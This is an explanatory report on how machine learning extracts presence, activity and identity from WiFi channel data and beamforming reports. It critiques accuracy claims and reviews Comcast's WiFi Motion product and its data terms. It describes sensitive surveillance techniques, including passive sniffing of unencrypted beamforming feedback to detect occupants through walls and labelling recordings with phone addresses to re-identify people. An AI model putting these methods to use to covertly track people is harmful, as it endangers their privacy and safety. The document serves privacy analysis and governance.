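# How machine learning turns WiFi, electricity meters and motion sensors into surveillance tools, and how that can be governed

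## How ordinary equipment becomes a sensor, and how identification is scored

A sensor is a device that responds to its surroundings and records the response. Cameras, radar and burglar alarms are designed as sensors, but other equipment can act as one incidentally. WiFi routers, electricity meters and the motion chips in phones all take measurements for practical purposes, and those measurements also change with what people do. A router's shift when someone walks nearby, a meter's when someone switches on a kettle, and a motion chip's when the person carrying the phone climbs the stairs. Machine learning has made these measurements easier to interpret, because a model can learn a pattern from examples even if nobody has worked out the physics behind it. Equipment bought for other purposes can therefore become usable for surveillance, sometimes years after installation.

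WiFi shows how this happens. Each transmission begins with symbols that the receiver knows in advance. By comparing the symbols that arrive with the ones it expected, the receiver estimates how the surroundings distorted the signal and corrects the rest of the message. Braga, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on WiFi biometrics, write the relationship as

R(f) = S(f) · H(f) + N(f)

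where S is the transmitted signal at frequency f, R is the received signal, N is noise and H is the effect of the path between the two devices. The receiver knows S and observes R, so it can estimate H. Engineers call the resulting set of values, a strength and a phase shift for each sub-frequency, channel state information (CSI). Walls and furniture affect H. So does a human body, which reflects, absorbs and bends the wave, and a person walking past changes H from moment to moment.

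In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recorded 197 volunteers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany as they walked back and forth through a WiFi field. They labelled each recording with the walker's identity, trained an ordinary neural network on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Their only signal processing was to put the inputs on a common scale. On one type of WiFi data, the network identified the right walker 99.5% of the time, although each person's recordings all came from a single visit.

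### Four steps from device to sensor

Four conditions came together in Karlsruhe, and other equipment needs the same four before it can reveal anything about people.

For a device to sense a person, the person must physically affect what it measures. Bodies disturb radio waves, a kettle draws current through the household meter, and each stride jolts the phone in a pocket. A model can't recover a fact about a person that doesn't affect the signal.

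The device must also measure the effect in enough detail, whatever purpose the measurement was designed for. WiFi hardware can report received signal strength, a single figure for the whole transmission. This is enough to detect or roughly locate a person, but Todt and colleagues consider it too coarse for finer inferences. Channel state information (CSI) comes from the same radio and covers dozens or even thousands of sub-frequencies, each interacting with the room a little differently.

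A WiFi device can make revealing measurements of channel state information (CSI) thousands of times a day without anyone being in a position to read them. CSI stays inside the network card, where ordinary software cannot reach it, and extracting it takes modified firmware that exists for only a few cards. Todt and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 6% of WiFi devices in use supported CSI extraction, while more than half supported beamforming feedback, a compressed channel report that devices broadcast unencrypted.

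Finally, training a model requires labelled data, meaning recordings paired with the right answers. Researchers running an experiment know who is walking, but an outsider has to get the labels some other way. Todt and colleagues suggest using the hardware address that a person's phone transmits. While people carry their phones, the address labels the WiFi recordings of them. A model trained on those recordings could then identify the same people on a day when they leave their phones at home, as civil rights organisations often advise protesters to do. Todt and colleagues describe this as a threat but did not test it. Phones that regularly change their address would make such labels harder to collect.

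### Latent capability and capability overhang

Installing the equipment largely fixes the coupling and the measurement, but access, labels and better models can all come later. A *latent capability* is something that installed hardware could already sense but that nobody has yet extracted from its signals. The term covers functions that need only new firmware, more labelled examples or a better algorithm, but not functions that need a new antenna.

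The Intel 5300, a WiFi card released in 2008, became the standard instrument for identifying people by WiFi after researchers wrote software to read channel state information (CSI) from it. Todt and colleagues found it still in use in studies published as late as 2023. By then researchers could do much more with the card's output, although the card itself had not changed.

*Capability overhang* is the gap between what installed hardware could reveal with the best available inference methods and what anyone extracts from it now. The gap consists of individual latent capabilities, such as telling two residents of a house apart. It can widen without anyone installing new hardware, because a better algorithm increases what every suitable device already in place could reveal.

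It is hard to measure what a device's data can reveal. A successful experiment shows that the capability was already there, but a failed one may show only that the method was weak. Todt and colleagues share their recordings only with researchers who request access, partly because the data might allow "currently still unknown" inferences.

### Presence, activity, attributes and identity

It also matters what someone tries to infer from the signal. Presence detection shows only whether anyone is there, but that can do harm by itself. In *Lend Me Your Beam*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied WiFi signals that reveal whether a building is occupied, which is useful to a burglar or stalker even without telling the occupants apart. Activity recognition identifies what a person is doing, and attribute inference estimates a characteristic such as height, age or gender.

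Identification means working out who a person is, though not necessarily by name. Todt and colleagues define it as linking recordings of the same individual from different times, and compare it to recognising a fellow passenger on the bus every morning. This linking is called *re-identification*, and a name can follow later from another source. Identification also makes the other inferences more serious, because it attaches an activity or attribute to a particular individual.

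A sensor that is good at identifying people is not necessarily good at the other tasks. In *MultiGait*, Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) recorded 199 people with eight kinds of sensor at once, including video cameras, radar, WiFi and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They scored activity, attributes and identity separately. For activity, they used four ways of walking, so guessing would score 25%, and tested the models on people who were not in the training data. Cameras and lidar scored between 89% and 98%. WiFi scored between 34% and 46%, even though the best WiFi systems identified the walker in more than 97% of recordings from a single session.

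When the same people appeared in both the training and test data, the WiFi activity scores rose to between 43% and 82%. The models had apparently learned much more about how particular people carry a crate than about what carrying a crate looks like in general.

Scores for attributes such as gender and age need similar care. Lidar identified participants' gender correctly in at least 95% of cases, while the accuracy of age estimates across five bands mostly stayed near the 20% expected from guessing. But the participants were all between 18 and 34, so the age bands were narrow. The result provides little evidence on whether the same sensors could tell a child from a pensioner.

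### Closed and open sets

Biometrics researchers distinguish verification, which checks whether a person is who they claim to be, from identification, which searches a list of candidates for the person in a new recording. The list is called the *gallery* and the new recording is called the *probe*. The main difficulty in interpreting published results is determining whose recordings may be used as probes.

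In a *closed-set test*, every person to be recognised was in the training data or, for systems that compare a probe with stored recordings, is already in the gallery. The Karlsruhe network can only identify people from its training data. Its last layer, called a softmax, assigns a probability to each of them, and the probabilities must add up to one. If a stranger walks past, the network still spreads its probability over the people it knows, and one of them gets the highest. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show how the model would behave with people outside the training data.

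An *open-set test* includes strangers, whom the system must reject. Usually, the system reports no match if the best score falls below a threshold. Nearly every use outside the laboratory is open-set, because many people in a shop or street are not in the gallery, the list of people the system can identify. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) notes that most academic work on identifying faces nonetheless assumes a closed set, and connects the problem to false arrests in which the search returned its nearest candidate even though the person in the image was missing from the gallery.

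With a threshold, the system can miss someone who is in the gallery or match someone to the wrong entry. Raising the threshold reduces wrong matches but increases misses. For this reason, *IREX 10*, an evaluation of iris recognition by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that no single number can fully describe identification accuracy. It compares algorithms by their miss rates at a fixed rate of wrong matches. According to NIST, the share of searches that rank the right person first is useful where a human reviewer always checks the candidates.

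### One visit or several

Closed-set tests also differ in when the recordings were made. In a single-session test, the training and test recordings come from the same visit. The person's shoes and the positions of the furniture and equipment stay the same, so a model may use any of these as well as the person's gait. In a *cross-session test*, the training and test recordings come from separate visits, so only features that last from one visit to the next can help identify the person.

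Identification is much less accurate across sessions than within one, even with sensors that record bodies in some detail. In *MultiGait*, Todt and colleagues recorded people in November 2024 and invited them back in February and March 2025. They trained the systems on the November and March recordings and tested them on the February ones. The best lidar system's accuracy fell from almost 100% within a session to 74–78% across sessions, depending on where the sensor stood. A leading video system's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 59–73%. WiFi and radar systems hardly did better than chance.

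Todt and colleagues leave open whether WiFi identification across months fails because of present methods or because the signals contain nothing stable enough to recognise. Such identification is a latent capability, achievable with a better model, only if the methods are at fault. The single-session score cannot settle the question, because it would be much the same in either case.

### Why accuracy falls as the list of candidates grows

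Six people are easier to tell apart than six thousand, because a larger group contains more people who resemble one another. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) models this mathematically for closed-set identification. In the simplest version, each person shows one pattern, and people who share a pattern are indistinguishable. If four people share a pattern, a guess among them is right one time in four. The expected accuracy across everyone is therefore the number of different patterns in the group divided by the number of people.

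Suppose a sensor can distinguish 1,000 equally common walking patterns but cannot tell apart people who share one. Among 100 people, most people have a pattern that no one else shares, and the expected accuracy is about 95%. Among 1,000 people, it is 63%. Among 10,000 people, an average of ten share each pattern, and the same sensor's accuracy drops to 10%.

Real patterns are not equally common, so Rocher and colleagues use two parameters, one for how much information the patterns carry and one for how many rare patterns there are. They fit both to results from small galleries and extrapolate to larger ones. By their model, a technique that scores 99% among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 should score about 21% among 10,000, a drop that could not be predicted from the score for 100 people alone.

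Accuracy falls much faster for some techniques than for others. Rocher and colleagues estimate that one face recognition system would still pick the right person out of the entire world population 62% of the time, whereas a method for recognising authors by their writing loses accuracy quickly beyond a few hundred or a thousand candidates. Their forecasts for machine-learning techniques were typically off by about 10 percentage points when the full gallery was ten times the size of the sample, and their tests did not include WiFi.

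Sensing experiments show the same decline. FreeSense, an early WiFi identification system, originally achieved 88.9% accuracy on six people. Todt and colleagues got between 63% and 92% with it on six people in *MultiGait*, and between 19% and 35% on all 199. A more recent WiFi system, however, stayed at about 98% or higher on the full group within one session. For electricity meters, *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning* (2024) reports that success rates also fall as the gallery grows from 2 to 67,309 households.

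### False matches and the base rate

The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. NIST's *False Match Rate (FMR)*, a glossary entry, defines it over single comparisons, and this detail matters because a search usually involves many. If a system compares each passer-by with N people on a list, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one false match as

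1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is roughly N times the false match rate when that rate is very small. A false match rate of 0.05% gives a stranger about a 0.5% chance of setting off an alarm if the list holds ten people. If the list holds 1,000, the chance is 39%. Some search algorithms adjust their scores to keep this figure steady as the list grows, and for those the formula does not apply.

The number of people walking past also affects what share of alarms are correct. In an invented example, 10,000 people pass a sensor and 10 of them are on a list. The system detects 99% of the people on the list and raises a false alarm for 0.5% of everyone else, counted per person after comparison with the whole list. It correctly flags about 10 people and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 9,990, so roughly one in six alarms is correct.

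The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how rare the people being sought are. The table shows variations of the example, all with a detection rate of 99%.

| People sought among 10,000 | False alarm rate per person | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 99 | 50 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
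| 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Better detection would barely help in the original example, because about five alarms in six would be false even if the system caught all ten people every time. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives a critical population size for screening systems, roughly one divided by the false alarm rate per person. At a rate of 0.5%, that is 200 people. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one false alarm is above 99% if errors are independent.

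Many WiFi studies omit the numbers needed for such a calculation. Braga and colleagues compared 16 systems and found that 62.5% of the papers gave neither false acceptance and false rejection rates nor the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where those two are equal. Some of the 16 were built for other tasks, such as counting people, so the omission is not always a fault. Braga and colleagues favour reporting the equal error rate, calculated for each user, but NIST has dropped it from its iris evaluation because it measures error at thresholds far from those that operators would choose.

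There is still good reason to look at individual users. Braga and colleagues tested a neural network that recognised 20 people by a hand held over a WiFi antenna. Its average equal error rate was only 0.14%, but 14 of the 20 people needed extreme thresholds to reach their own best balance of errors, so a single threshold for everyone would have worked badly for some of them.

None of these error rates can be calculated from closed-set accuracy, because closed-set tests include no strangers. When a system scores 99.5%, the remaining 0.5% are known people whom it confused with other known people, so 0.5% is not its false match rate. A closed-set classifier trained on the ten people in the example, with no option to report "no match", could score 99.5% in the laboratory and still identify every one of the 9,990 other passers-by on the same street as somebody on the list. A threshold would reduce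 that number, but measuring the reduction requires a test that includes strangers.

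## What WiFi signals record about people

A WiFi signal reaches its receiver along many paths at once. Part of it crosses the room directly, and the rest arrives slightly later after bouncing off walls, furniture and people. In the equation R(f) = S(f) · H(f) + N(f), the term H describes what the surroundings do to the signal, and it is the sum of all these paths. Xiao and colleagues write it as

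H(f) = Σ αₗ · e^(−j2πfτₗ)

where each path l has a strength αₗ and a travel time τₗ. The exponential turns the travel time into a phase, which is the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. Waves that arrive in step strengthen each other, while waves that arrive out of step partly cancel.

### How a moving body changes the signal

At 5 GHz, a common WiFi frequency, the waves are about 6 centimetres long. If a person moves so that the reflection off their body travels 3 centimetres further, the reflection arrives half a cycle later and may weaken the direct signal it had previously strengthened. If the direct signal has a strength of 1 and the reflection a strength of 0.2, the amplitude (strength) of the combined signal varies between 0.8 and 1.2 as the person walks, and its phase shifts by up to about 12 degrees either way.

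A person walking at one metre per second can change the length of the reflected path by up to two metres per second, because the wave travels both to the body and back. That produces about 33 swings a second. Breathing has a much smaller effect, but a rhythmic one. A chest movement of 5 millimetres changes the path by at most a centimetre, or a sixth of a cycle. A few measurements a second are enough to detect that rhythm, while following a walking body in detail takes far more.

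Channel state information (CSI) captures these changes as a matrix with one complex number for each combination of transmitting antenna, receiving antenna and sub-frequency. The size of each number gives the change in amplitude, and its angle gives the phase shift. *Validation of Practicality for CSI Sensing Utilizing Machine Learning* (Tanaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, 2024) used three antennas at each end and 30 sub-frequencies, so each measurement of the channel contained 3 × 3 × 30 = 270 complex numbers. Each sub-frequency has a slightly different wavelength, so a person taking a single step can strengthen the signal on one and weaken it on another. A model learns from how the whole matrix changes over time.

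The phase values are harder to use than the amplitudes because the sender and the receiver run on separate clocks, and the mismatch adds a random phase offset to every packet. Many systems therefore use only the amplitudes and lose some of the finer detail.

Sensing systems also need a steady supply of packets to measure. Dong, Yang and Srivastava (2026) report in *FuseFi* that most systems send 100 to 1,000 extra packets a second to provide this, which can cut a network's throughput by more than 40%. They then examined the traffic of a mock household with one router and ten other devices. During video streaming, web browsing and gaming on the 5 GHz band, about 70% of packets carried only acknowledgements and other signalling, with no user data. Each of those packets still gives the receiver a fresh estimate of the channel. Their system learned to recognise activities from this irregular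 traffic without adding any packets. A household's normal WiFi use can therefore supply the measurements, if someone can read them from the chip.

### How devices broadcast a compressed copy

Many newer WiFi devices also transmit a compressed version of the same measurement. Since the WiFi 5 standard (802.11ac), an access point with several antennas can aim its signal at a particular client, such as a phone or a television. This is called beamforming. The access point needs to know the channel between itself and the client, so the two devices regularly go through an exchange called sounding. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*, break it into four steps:

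1. The access point broadcasts an announcement and then a sounding packet, which contains symbols that the client knows in advance but no data.
2. The client uses these symbols to estimate the channel matrix H for each sub-frequency. At this point it has the CSI.
3. The client breaks the matrix down mathematically, keeps the part that the access point needs for aiming, and converts that part into a set of angles.
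4. The client sends the angles back, along with the average signal quality of each data stream.

The returned report is the beamforming feedback information (BFI). The mathematical step is a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix for sub-frequency k into three:

Hₖ = Uₖ Sₖ Vₖ†

V describes how the access point should combine its antennas to aim at the client, S gives the strength of each beam, and U describes the matching combination at the client's end. The client drops U, reports S only as an average over all sub-frequencies, and keeps one column of V for each data stream. It also removes each column's absolute phase, keeping only the phase differences between antennas.

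The reports still contain a good deal of detail. With four antennas at the access point and two data streams, each sub-frequency requires ten angles. Xiao and colleagues captured reports of this kind covering 234 sub-frequencies, so each report contained 2,340 angles. The client rounds the angles to save space. Eight of the ten client devices in their tests used six bits for one type of angle and four for the other, while the other two, an iPhone and an iPad, used four bits and two.

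Zhang and colleagues found ways to reconstruct usable CSI from a captured report, even though the client discards part of the matrix and nobody can simply reverse the decomposition. They tested the result against security systems that use CSI to recognise a device or person, or to generate a secret key. When the client had one antenna, their attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on the first attempt. With several antennas, it succeeded 73% of the time within five attempts. These figures do not measure how closely the reconstruction matched the original, but the attack could hardly have worked so often if compression had removed most of the useful detail.

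### Who can read CSI and BFI

Xiao and colleagues count only three chipset families that let a user extract CSI, and the available tools work only with particular generations of hardware. According to *BeamSense* (2023), Nexmon CSI works with some 802.11ac devices, and AX CSI works with devices that use the later 802.11ax standard.

An ordinary WiFi card can capture BFI. The client sends it unencrypted, so a listener can read it without knowing the network password or joining the network. Xiao and colleagues used a Dell laptop with its standard antennas and Wireshark, a widely used program for inspecting network traffic. The laptop transmitted nothing, which makes this kind of listening very hard to detect.

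The estimate given earlier, that under 6% of deployed devices allow CSI extraction while over half support BFI, comes from a city-scale measurement in *Enabling Ubiquitous WiFi Sensing with Beamforming Reports* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Xiao and colleagues give a higher BFI figure, over 73%, but for devices that comply with 802.11ac or newer standards. The share of devices that send BFI has probably risen since 2023 as people have replaced older ones.

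These figures matter most for outsiders and independent researchers, because a company that writes or commissions a router's firmware can arrange its own access to the chip's measurements.

BFI also lets an outsider observe a building better than CSI does. CSI measured from outside a house describes the channel between the access point and the outsider's own antenna. The wall weakens that signal, and people walking past in the street disturb it. A BFI report describes the channel between two devices inside the house, and because it is sent as digital data, it normally arrives either intact or not at all. Todt and colleagues add that one listener can collect reports from every client in range, and each client's position gives a different view of the same room.

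### Detecting people through a wall

Xiao and colleagues tested how useful this advantage is with LeakyBeam, an attack designed to detect from outside whether anyone is in a building. They used eight access points from six manufacturers in three environments, and placed the client device in three positions in each. Eight volunteers acted as occupants. For every combination of access point and layout, the researchers made 54 recordings of 30 seconds each, one third with nobody present, one third with someone moving and one third with someone keeping still.

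LeakyBeam detects a moving person by measuring how much the signal varies over ten successive reports and comparing this with a threshold calculated from a long reference recording of the same signal. The attacker therefore does not have to train a model inside the building. Used alone, this method correctly identified 99.7% of empty recordings but only 57.9% of occupied ones, because it mostly missed people who kept still.

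LeakyBeam uses the signal's phase to detect the breathing of people who are sitting or lying still. The random offset in the phase is the same for all of an access point's antennas, because they share one oscillator, so comparing the antennas cancels it. LeakyBeam then subtracts the average signal over time, which removes most of the contribution of walls and furniture. The remaining signal is noise spread over many frequencies if the room is empty, but its power is concentrated around a few if someone is breathing. Adding this step raised the share of occupied recordings that LeakyBeam recognised to 82.7% and slightly lowered the share of empty ones, to 96.7%.

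The researchers also ran an existing CSI attack on the same laptop. They scored both attacks by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on occupied and empty recordings, so guessing scores 50%. The CSI attack scored 68.3% directly outside the residence and 50.6% from five metres away. LeakyBeam still scored about 88% from 20 metres, but failed at 25 metres because the laptop no longer received enough reports. The comparison somewhat favours LeakyBeam, since the CSI attack relied only on changes in amplitude and could not detect people who kept still.

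Movement outside the building produced a larger difference. The table shows how often each method correctly recognised an empty building.

| Conditions at the listener | CSI attack | LeakyBeam |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| People moving nearby | 50.2% | 93.3% |
| Listener moving | 17.9% | 96.7% |

LeakyBeam misclassified about one in six recordings of occupied buildings as empty, which is the error that would matter most to a burglar. Listening for longer might reduce these errors, but the method could miss someone asleep where the signal barely reaches every time. A robot vacuum cleaner could make an empty building seem occupied. The method also assumes that the client device stays in place, which is more likely for a television than a phone.

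An earlier BFI sensing method scored between 84% and 92% in the same three environments where LeakyBeam scored between 89% and 91%, so LeakyBeam did not depend on an unusually clever algorithm. Researchers had built much of this capability for useful sensing before anyone tested it as an attack.

### Activity and posture in a new room

Other researchers have tried to extract more than presence. Zhang and colleagues list BFI systems that monitor breathing, recognise activities and detect which keys customers press on a payment terminal. Tanaka and colleagues cite a study in which a neural network turned CSI into a *dense pose*, a detailed map of where the body's surface is. These tasks are harder than occupancy detection because the system must recognise a particular pattern, not just detect a change.

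Tanaka and colleagues, most of whom work at the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank, tested how well such patterns carry over from one room to another. They placed a router and a receiver in a 5-by-3-metre room and recorded a person standing, sitting or lying down between them. They collected 2,000 samples of each posture, trained five kinds of model on 90% of the samples and tested them on the rest. Two of the models, including a neural network, reached at least 85% accuracy.

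The researchers then moved to a 6.6 by 4.7 metre room, kept the router and receiver at the same height and distance, and collected 300 new samples. The accuracy of all five models fell to about 30%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three postures.

The first score may be somewhat inflated because the researchers drew the test samples at random from the same collection as the training samples, so some test samples may have been recorded moments before or after training samples. Their data also don't show how much a room must change before a model fails. They suggest that moving furniture could be enough, but they tested a different room, not the same room with the furniture moved. Still, the result shows that a model that recognizes posture well in one room can be useless in another.

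The multipath equation helps to explain why. The signal that a sitting person produces depends on how the reflection off their body combines with every other path, and a new room changes those other paths. *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 papers, names two further causes. Devices differ in their antennas, chips and bandwidth, so a model trained on one may fail on another. People's height, weight, build and clothes also vary, which changes how they absorb and reflect the signal. In the *MultiGait* experiment described earlier, WiFi activity scores were much lower for participants who were missing from the training data.

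Researchers have several ways to reduce the loss. Some place antennas all around the person, so that the direction the person faces matters less. Others convert the signal into a measure of how fast parts of the body are moving, which depends less on the room than raw CSI does. Larger datasets also help. Wang and colleagues describe one system, trained on about 30,000 samples, that worked despite changes in a person's position and direction and could adapt to a new environment from a few labelled examples.

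A resident can provide those few examples by standing, sitting and lying down while an app records the signal, but a stranger outside the house cannot ask the occupants to do this. A company with equipment in many homes could collect examples from customers who agree to help, and use them to train a model that works better in other homes.

Occupancy detection avoids much of this problem. LeakyBeam compares each building's signal with its own past, so it doesn't need data on how a sitting person affects the signal in that room. Its accuracy ranged from 88.5% to 91.2% across the three environments.

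### Motion detection as a commercial product

The WiFi sensing that companies now sell to households is mostly motion detection, the task that depends least on the room. The largest launch so far is by Comcast, a US internet provider, which introduced WiFi Motion in 2025, at first as a preview for selected customers. In August 2026, Comcast added it to a free package called Xfinity Shield.

WiFi Motion measures disturbances in the signal between the customer's gateway (a combined modem and router) and up to three stationary devices. Comcast tells customers to imagine an oval connecting the gateway to each device. When something moves inside an oval, the app sends a notification naming the device that sensed it, but not the exact location. Customers can review the past seven days of these events.

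At the highest sensitivity, the wave of a hand may trigger Comcast's motion detection system. Comcast suggests lower settings for people who share walls with their neighbours, which implies that the system can pick up movement next door. Customers can also exclude pets of up to about 40 pounds (18 kilograms), but Comcast warns that the system cannot always distinguish them from small children. The pet setting affects only notifications and the event history. The gateway still detects the movement, and the app still shows it live.

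Comcast (2026) said in its launch announcement that the feature works without "recording video, capturing images or identifying individuals". But knowing a household's routine can be enough to work out who is moving. On another page, Comcast suggests putting a sensing area near the front door so that parents know whether their children got home from school on time. The system detects only that something moved, and the parents infer who it was because they know who should be arriving at that hour.

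WiFi Motion is off by default. To turn it on, a customer selects it in the app, accepts Comcast's service agreement and privacy policy, and chooses the devices. No step requires the agreement of anyone else who lives in or visits the home.

TechSpot reports that the feature arrived in an app update and works with Comcast's XB7 gateway and later models. Homes that already had one of these gateways needed no new equipment. The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors* cites a warning by the technology journalist Alex Blake that a future update could switch the feature on for everyone. The headline's figure describes the potential reach. Comcast says the whole package protects "tens of millions of homes and devices", but its announcement does not give the number of customers who have turned on motion sensing.

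Rogers, a Canadian provider, has a feature similar to Comcast's that customers must also activate themselves. The Next Web reports that the smart-home company Plume has offered WiFi sensing since 2020, while Linksys launched a service in 2021 and later dropped it. The security company ADT has bought Origin Wireless, one of the pioneers of the method. Qualcomm and MediaTek are building sensing into their newer WiFi chips, following the 2025 approval of 802.11bf, a WiFi sensing standard.

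The week of past events in the app is a record of when people moved around their home. Comcast says it does not monitor the motion or the notifications, but its terms allow it to disclose information from WiFi Motion to third parties "without further notice to you". The clause applies "subject to applicable law" and covers law enforcement investigations, disputes to which Comcast is a party, court orders and subpoenas. The Next Web notes that Comcast does not specify what information it might hand over, or to which third parties other than law enforcement.

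Comcast's *Guidance for Law Enforcement* (2026) sets a stricter procedure for civil matters than this wording suggests. Comcast releases a subscriber's records only under an order signed by a judge, not a subpoena signed by a lawyer, and only after the subscriber has received notice and had a chance to object. This protects, for example, a customer whose former spouse wants the records for a divorce case. The requirement does not apply to criminal investigations, where the police may want the same records to establish whether someone was at home.

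## How well WiFi identifies people

Comcast's motion alerts don't identify who moved. Researchers have spent about a decade testing whether software can identify people from the WiFi signal alone, mostly with very small groups. *BFId*, by Todt and colleagues, lists 24 earlier systems that identify people from channel state information (CSI). Researchers tested 18 of those systems on 20 people or fewer, and only one on more than 50. In most of the experiments people walked, but in some they sat, stood, typed or moved their lips.

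The Karlsruhe experiment had 197 participants, almost twice as many as the largest of these, and was the first to identify people from beamforming feedback information (BFI).

### One visit to the laboratory

The participants came from a student panel and were 23 years old on average. In November 2024, each spent up to an hour walking back and forth in the same laboratory. They walked normally 40 times and 20 times in each of four other ways: at a faster pace, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. Technical faults spoiled some recordings, which left 161 people with usable BFI and 170 with usable CSI.

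The researchers used ordinary equipment, with two TP-Link access points, one for each kind of data, and Intel WiFi cards as receivers. They placed receivers in four positions, which they call perspectives. In perspective 1, the signal ran parallel to the walking path. In perspectives 2 and 3, it crossed the path, with the antennas 2.1 metres high in perspective 2 and at about hip height in perspective 3. In perspective 4, the receiver was in a neighbouring room, and nobody walked through the direct line between it and the access point.

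For each kind of data, the researchers trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design that reads a sequence one measurement at a time and retains information from earlier ones. The network received 740 numbers from each BFI report (ten angles for each of 74 groups of sub-frequencies) and 212 from each CSI measurement. A normal walk produced about 40 BFI reports or 1,240 CSI measurements. The network also received the time since the previous measurement, because people walk at different speeds and packets arrive irregularly.

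The researchers trained the network on 80% of the normal walks and tested it on the other 20%, or about eight walks per person. Over five random splits, the average accuracy was 99.5% for BFI and 82.4% for CSI. Random guessing among 161 people would be right 0.6% of the time.

Todt and colleagues had expected CSI to do slightly better than BFI, because a device calculates BFI from CSI and discards some detail. They suggest that discarding it may also remove noise. The plain network may also have handled CSI badly. Its accuracy rose slightly when the researchers discarded half of the CSI measurements in each walk, possibly because the LSTM forgets the start of a long sequence. LW-WiID, a network designed for CSI, did better than the plain network on the same recordings. The lower CSI score is therefore weak evidence that CSI identifies people less well.

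BFI also needed few training examples. When the researchers trained on only 20% of the walks, about eight per person, accuracy stayed above 90% with BFI but fell to 28% with CSI. Discarding many of the BFI reports also made little difference to accuracy. This matters outside the laboratory because the researchers had tuned their network traffic to trigger as many reports as possible, and a normal network would probably produce fewer.

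### Other walking styles and other positions

People walk differently when they hurry or carry something, so Todt and colleagues took the models trained on normal walking and tested them on other styles without retraining. With BFI, the models still identified people reliably in every style, although somewhat less well when people hurried or used the turnstile. With CSI, accuracy was between 50% and 60% for people carrying a backpack or crate and about 10% for people hurrying or using the turnstile.

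The BFI result makes the threat more realistic, but it is unclear what the network had learned. Hurrying changes how the legs move, so a network that still recognises the person probably relies partly on something other than gait, such as body size or the clothes worn that day. Each participant performed all the walking styles in the same visit, so the test cannot separate these explanations. Todt and colleagues say they do not understand how gait affects the BFI reports.

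Position mattered much more than walking style. The network identified people well from any of the four perspectives, including the one in the neighbouring room, if the training and test recordings came from the same perspective. When the researchers trained it on perspective 1 and tested it on the others, accuracy fell below 5%. The best result for any mismatched pair was a little over 25%, for BFI from perspectives 2 and 3, which differed only in height.

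The researchers had predicted this failure. How a body disturbs the signal between an access point and a client depends on the angles and walls involved, and a client elsewhere in the room receives a different mixture of reflections. Someone listening to BFI could train a separate model for each client, but each model works only while its client stays in the same place.

### What the empty-room check rules out

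An accuracy as high as 99.5% made the researchers suspicious. Each participant's recordings came from a single hour, and the equipment or the room might have changed slightly between hours. If so, the network could have learned to recognise the hour rather than the person.

The researchers had recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before each participant began. They ran the trained BFI model on these recordings and checked whether its two most likely answers included the person who had just left or the person about to enter. They allowed two answers because most of these recordings fell between two participants. The model was correct 2.34% of the time, compared with about 1.2% expected from guessing.

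This rules out the simplest form of the problem, in which the background signal alone identifies the session. If it did, the model would have matched many of the empty rooms to the right people. The check is less informative about background changes that appear only in combination with movement. Nothing moves in an empty room, so these recordings were unlike anything in the training data, and the model may have had no useful way to respond to them.

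The check also cannot detect anything that participants bring with them. Shoes, trousers, a phone in a pocket or a sore knee would be absent from the empty room but present in all of that person's walks. The researchers had asked participants not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. They note that this could have made identification easier, by leaving the gait unobstructed, or harder, by making people look more alike to the sensor. Nobody changed clothes between the training and test walks. The only way to find out how much these things mattered was to invite people back on another day.

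### The same people months later

*MultiGait* recorded 199 participants, about a third of them in more than one session (36 came twice and 28 came three times). The first session took place in the same month as the *BFId* recordings and used the same walking styles and models of WiFi equipment, so the two studies probably share many of their recordings.

Todt and colleagues tested 35 combinations of sensor and recognition system, most of them from four positions. The table shows the best score for each sensor across all systems and positions.

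| Sensor | Within one session | Across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 100% | 78.4% |
| Depth camera | 100% | 76.7% |
| Video camera | 100% | 73.2% |
| Thermal camera (long-wave infrared) | 100% | 71.7% |
| Near-infrared camera | 100% | 53.8% |
| Radar | 83.4% | 9.1% |
| WiFi (CSI) | 99.6% | 2.1% |
| WiFi (BFI) | 99.3% | 1.2% |

Guessing among 199 people would be right about 0.5% of the time. Todt and colleagues conclude that neither WiFi nor radar did significantly better than chance, although the best radar result, from one position, looks better than chance to us in a way that the WiFi scores do not. The BFI system identified the walker in between 97% and 99% of walks within a session, but in about 1% of walks across sessions.

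News coverage in August 2026 repeated the 99.5% figure without mentioning that each person's recordings came from a single visit. The cross-session figure is the relevant one for recognising a returning customer, or a protester who walked past last month. The 99.5% figure is closer to what an operator might achieve when following people around a building for an hour, provided they walked alone and the WiFi devices stayed in place.

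The camera and lidar results help narrow down the cause. All eight sensors recorded the same walks, and several could still identify most of the returning participants. Something about their bodies or gaits had therefore stayed recognisable over the months, even though the WiFi systems did not pick it up.

### How random splits inflate scores

The two kinds of test also give very different results in other fields that use radio signals. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, studied systems that identify drones by their radio transmissions. Researchers in this field typically make a few long recordings, cut them into thousands of short segments and divide the segments at random between training and testing. Almost every test segment then shares its background noise and signal path with neighbouring segments in the training data, so a model can score well by recognising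 the recording rather than the drone.

Shulman demonstrated this with simulated signals from two classes. He made the real difference between the classes so small that no method could correctly classify more than about 65% of segments from a new recording. He then gave each recording a distinctive background unrelated to its class, which he steadily strengthened.

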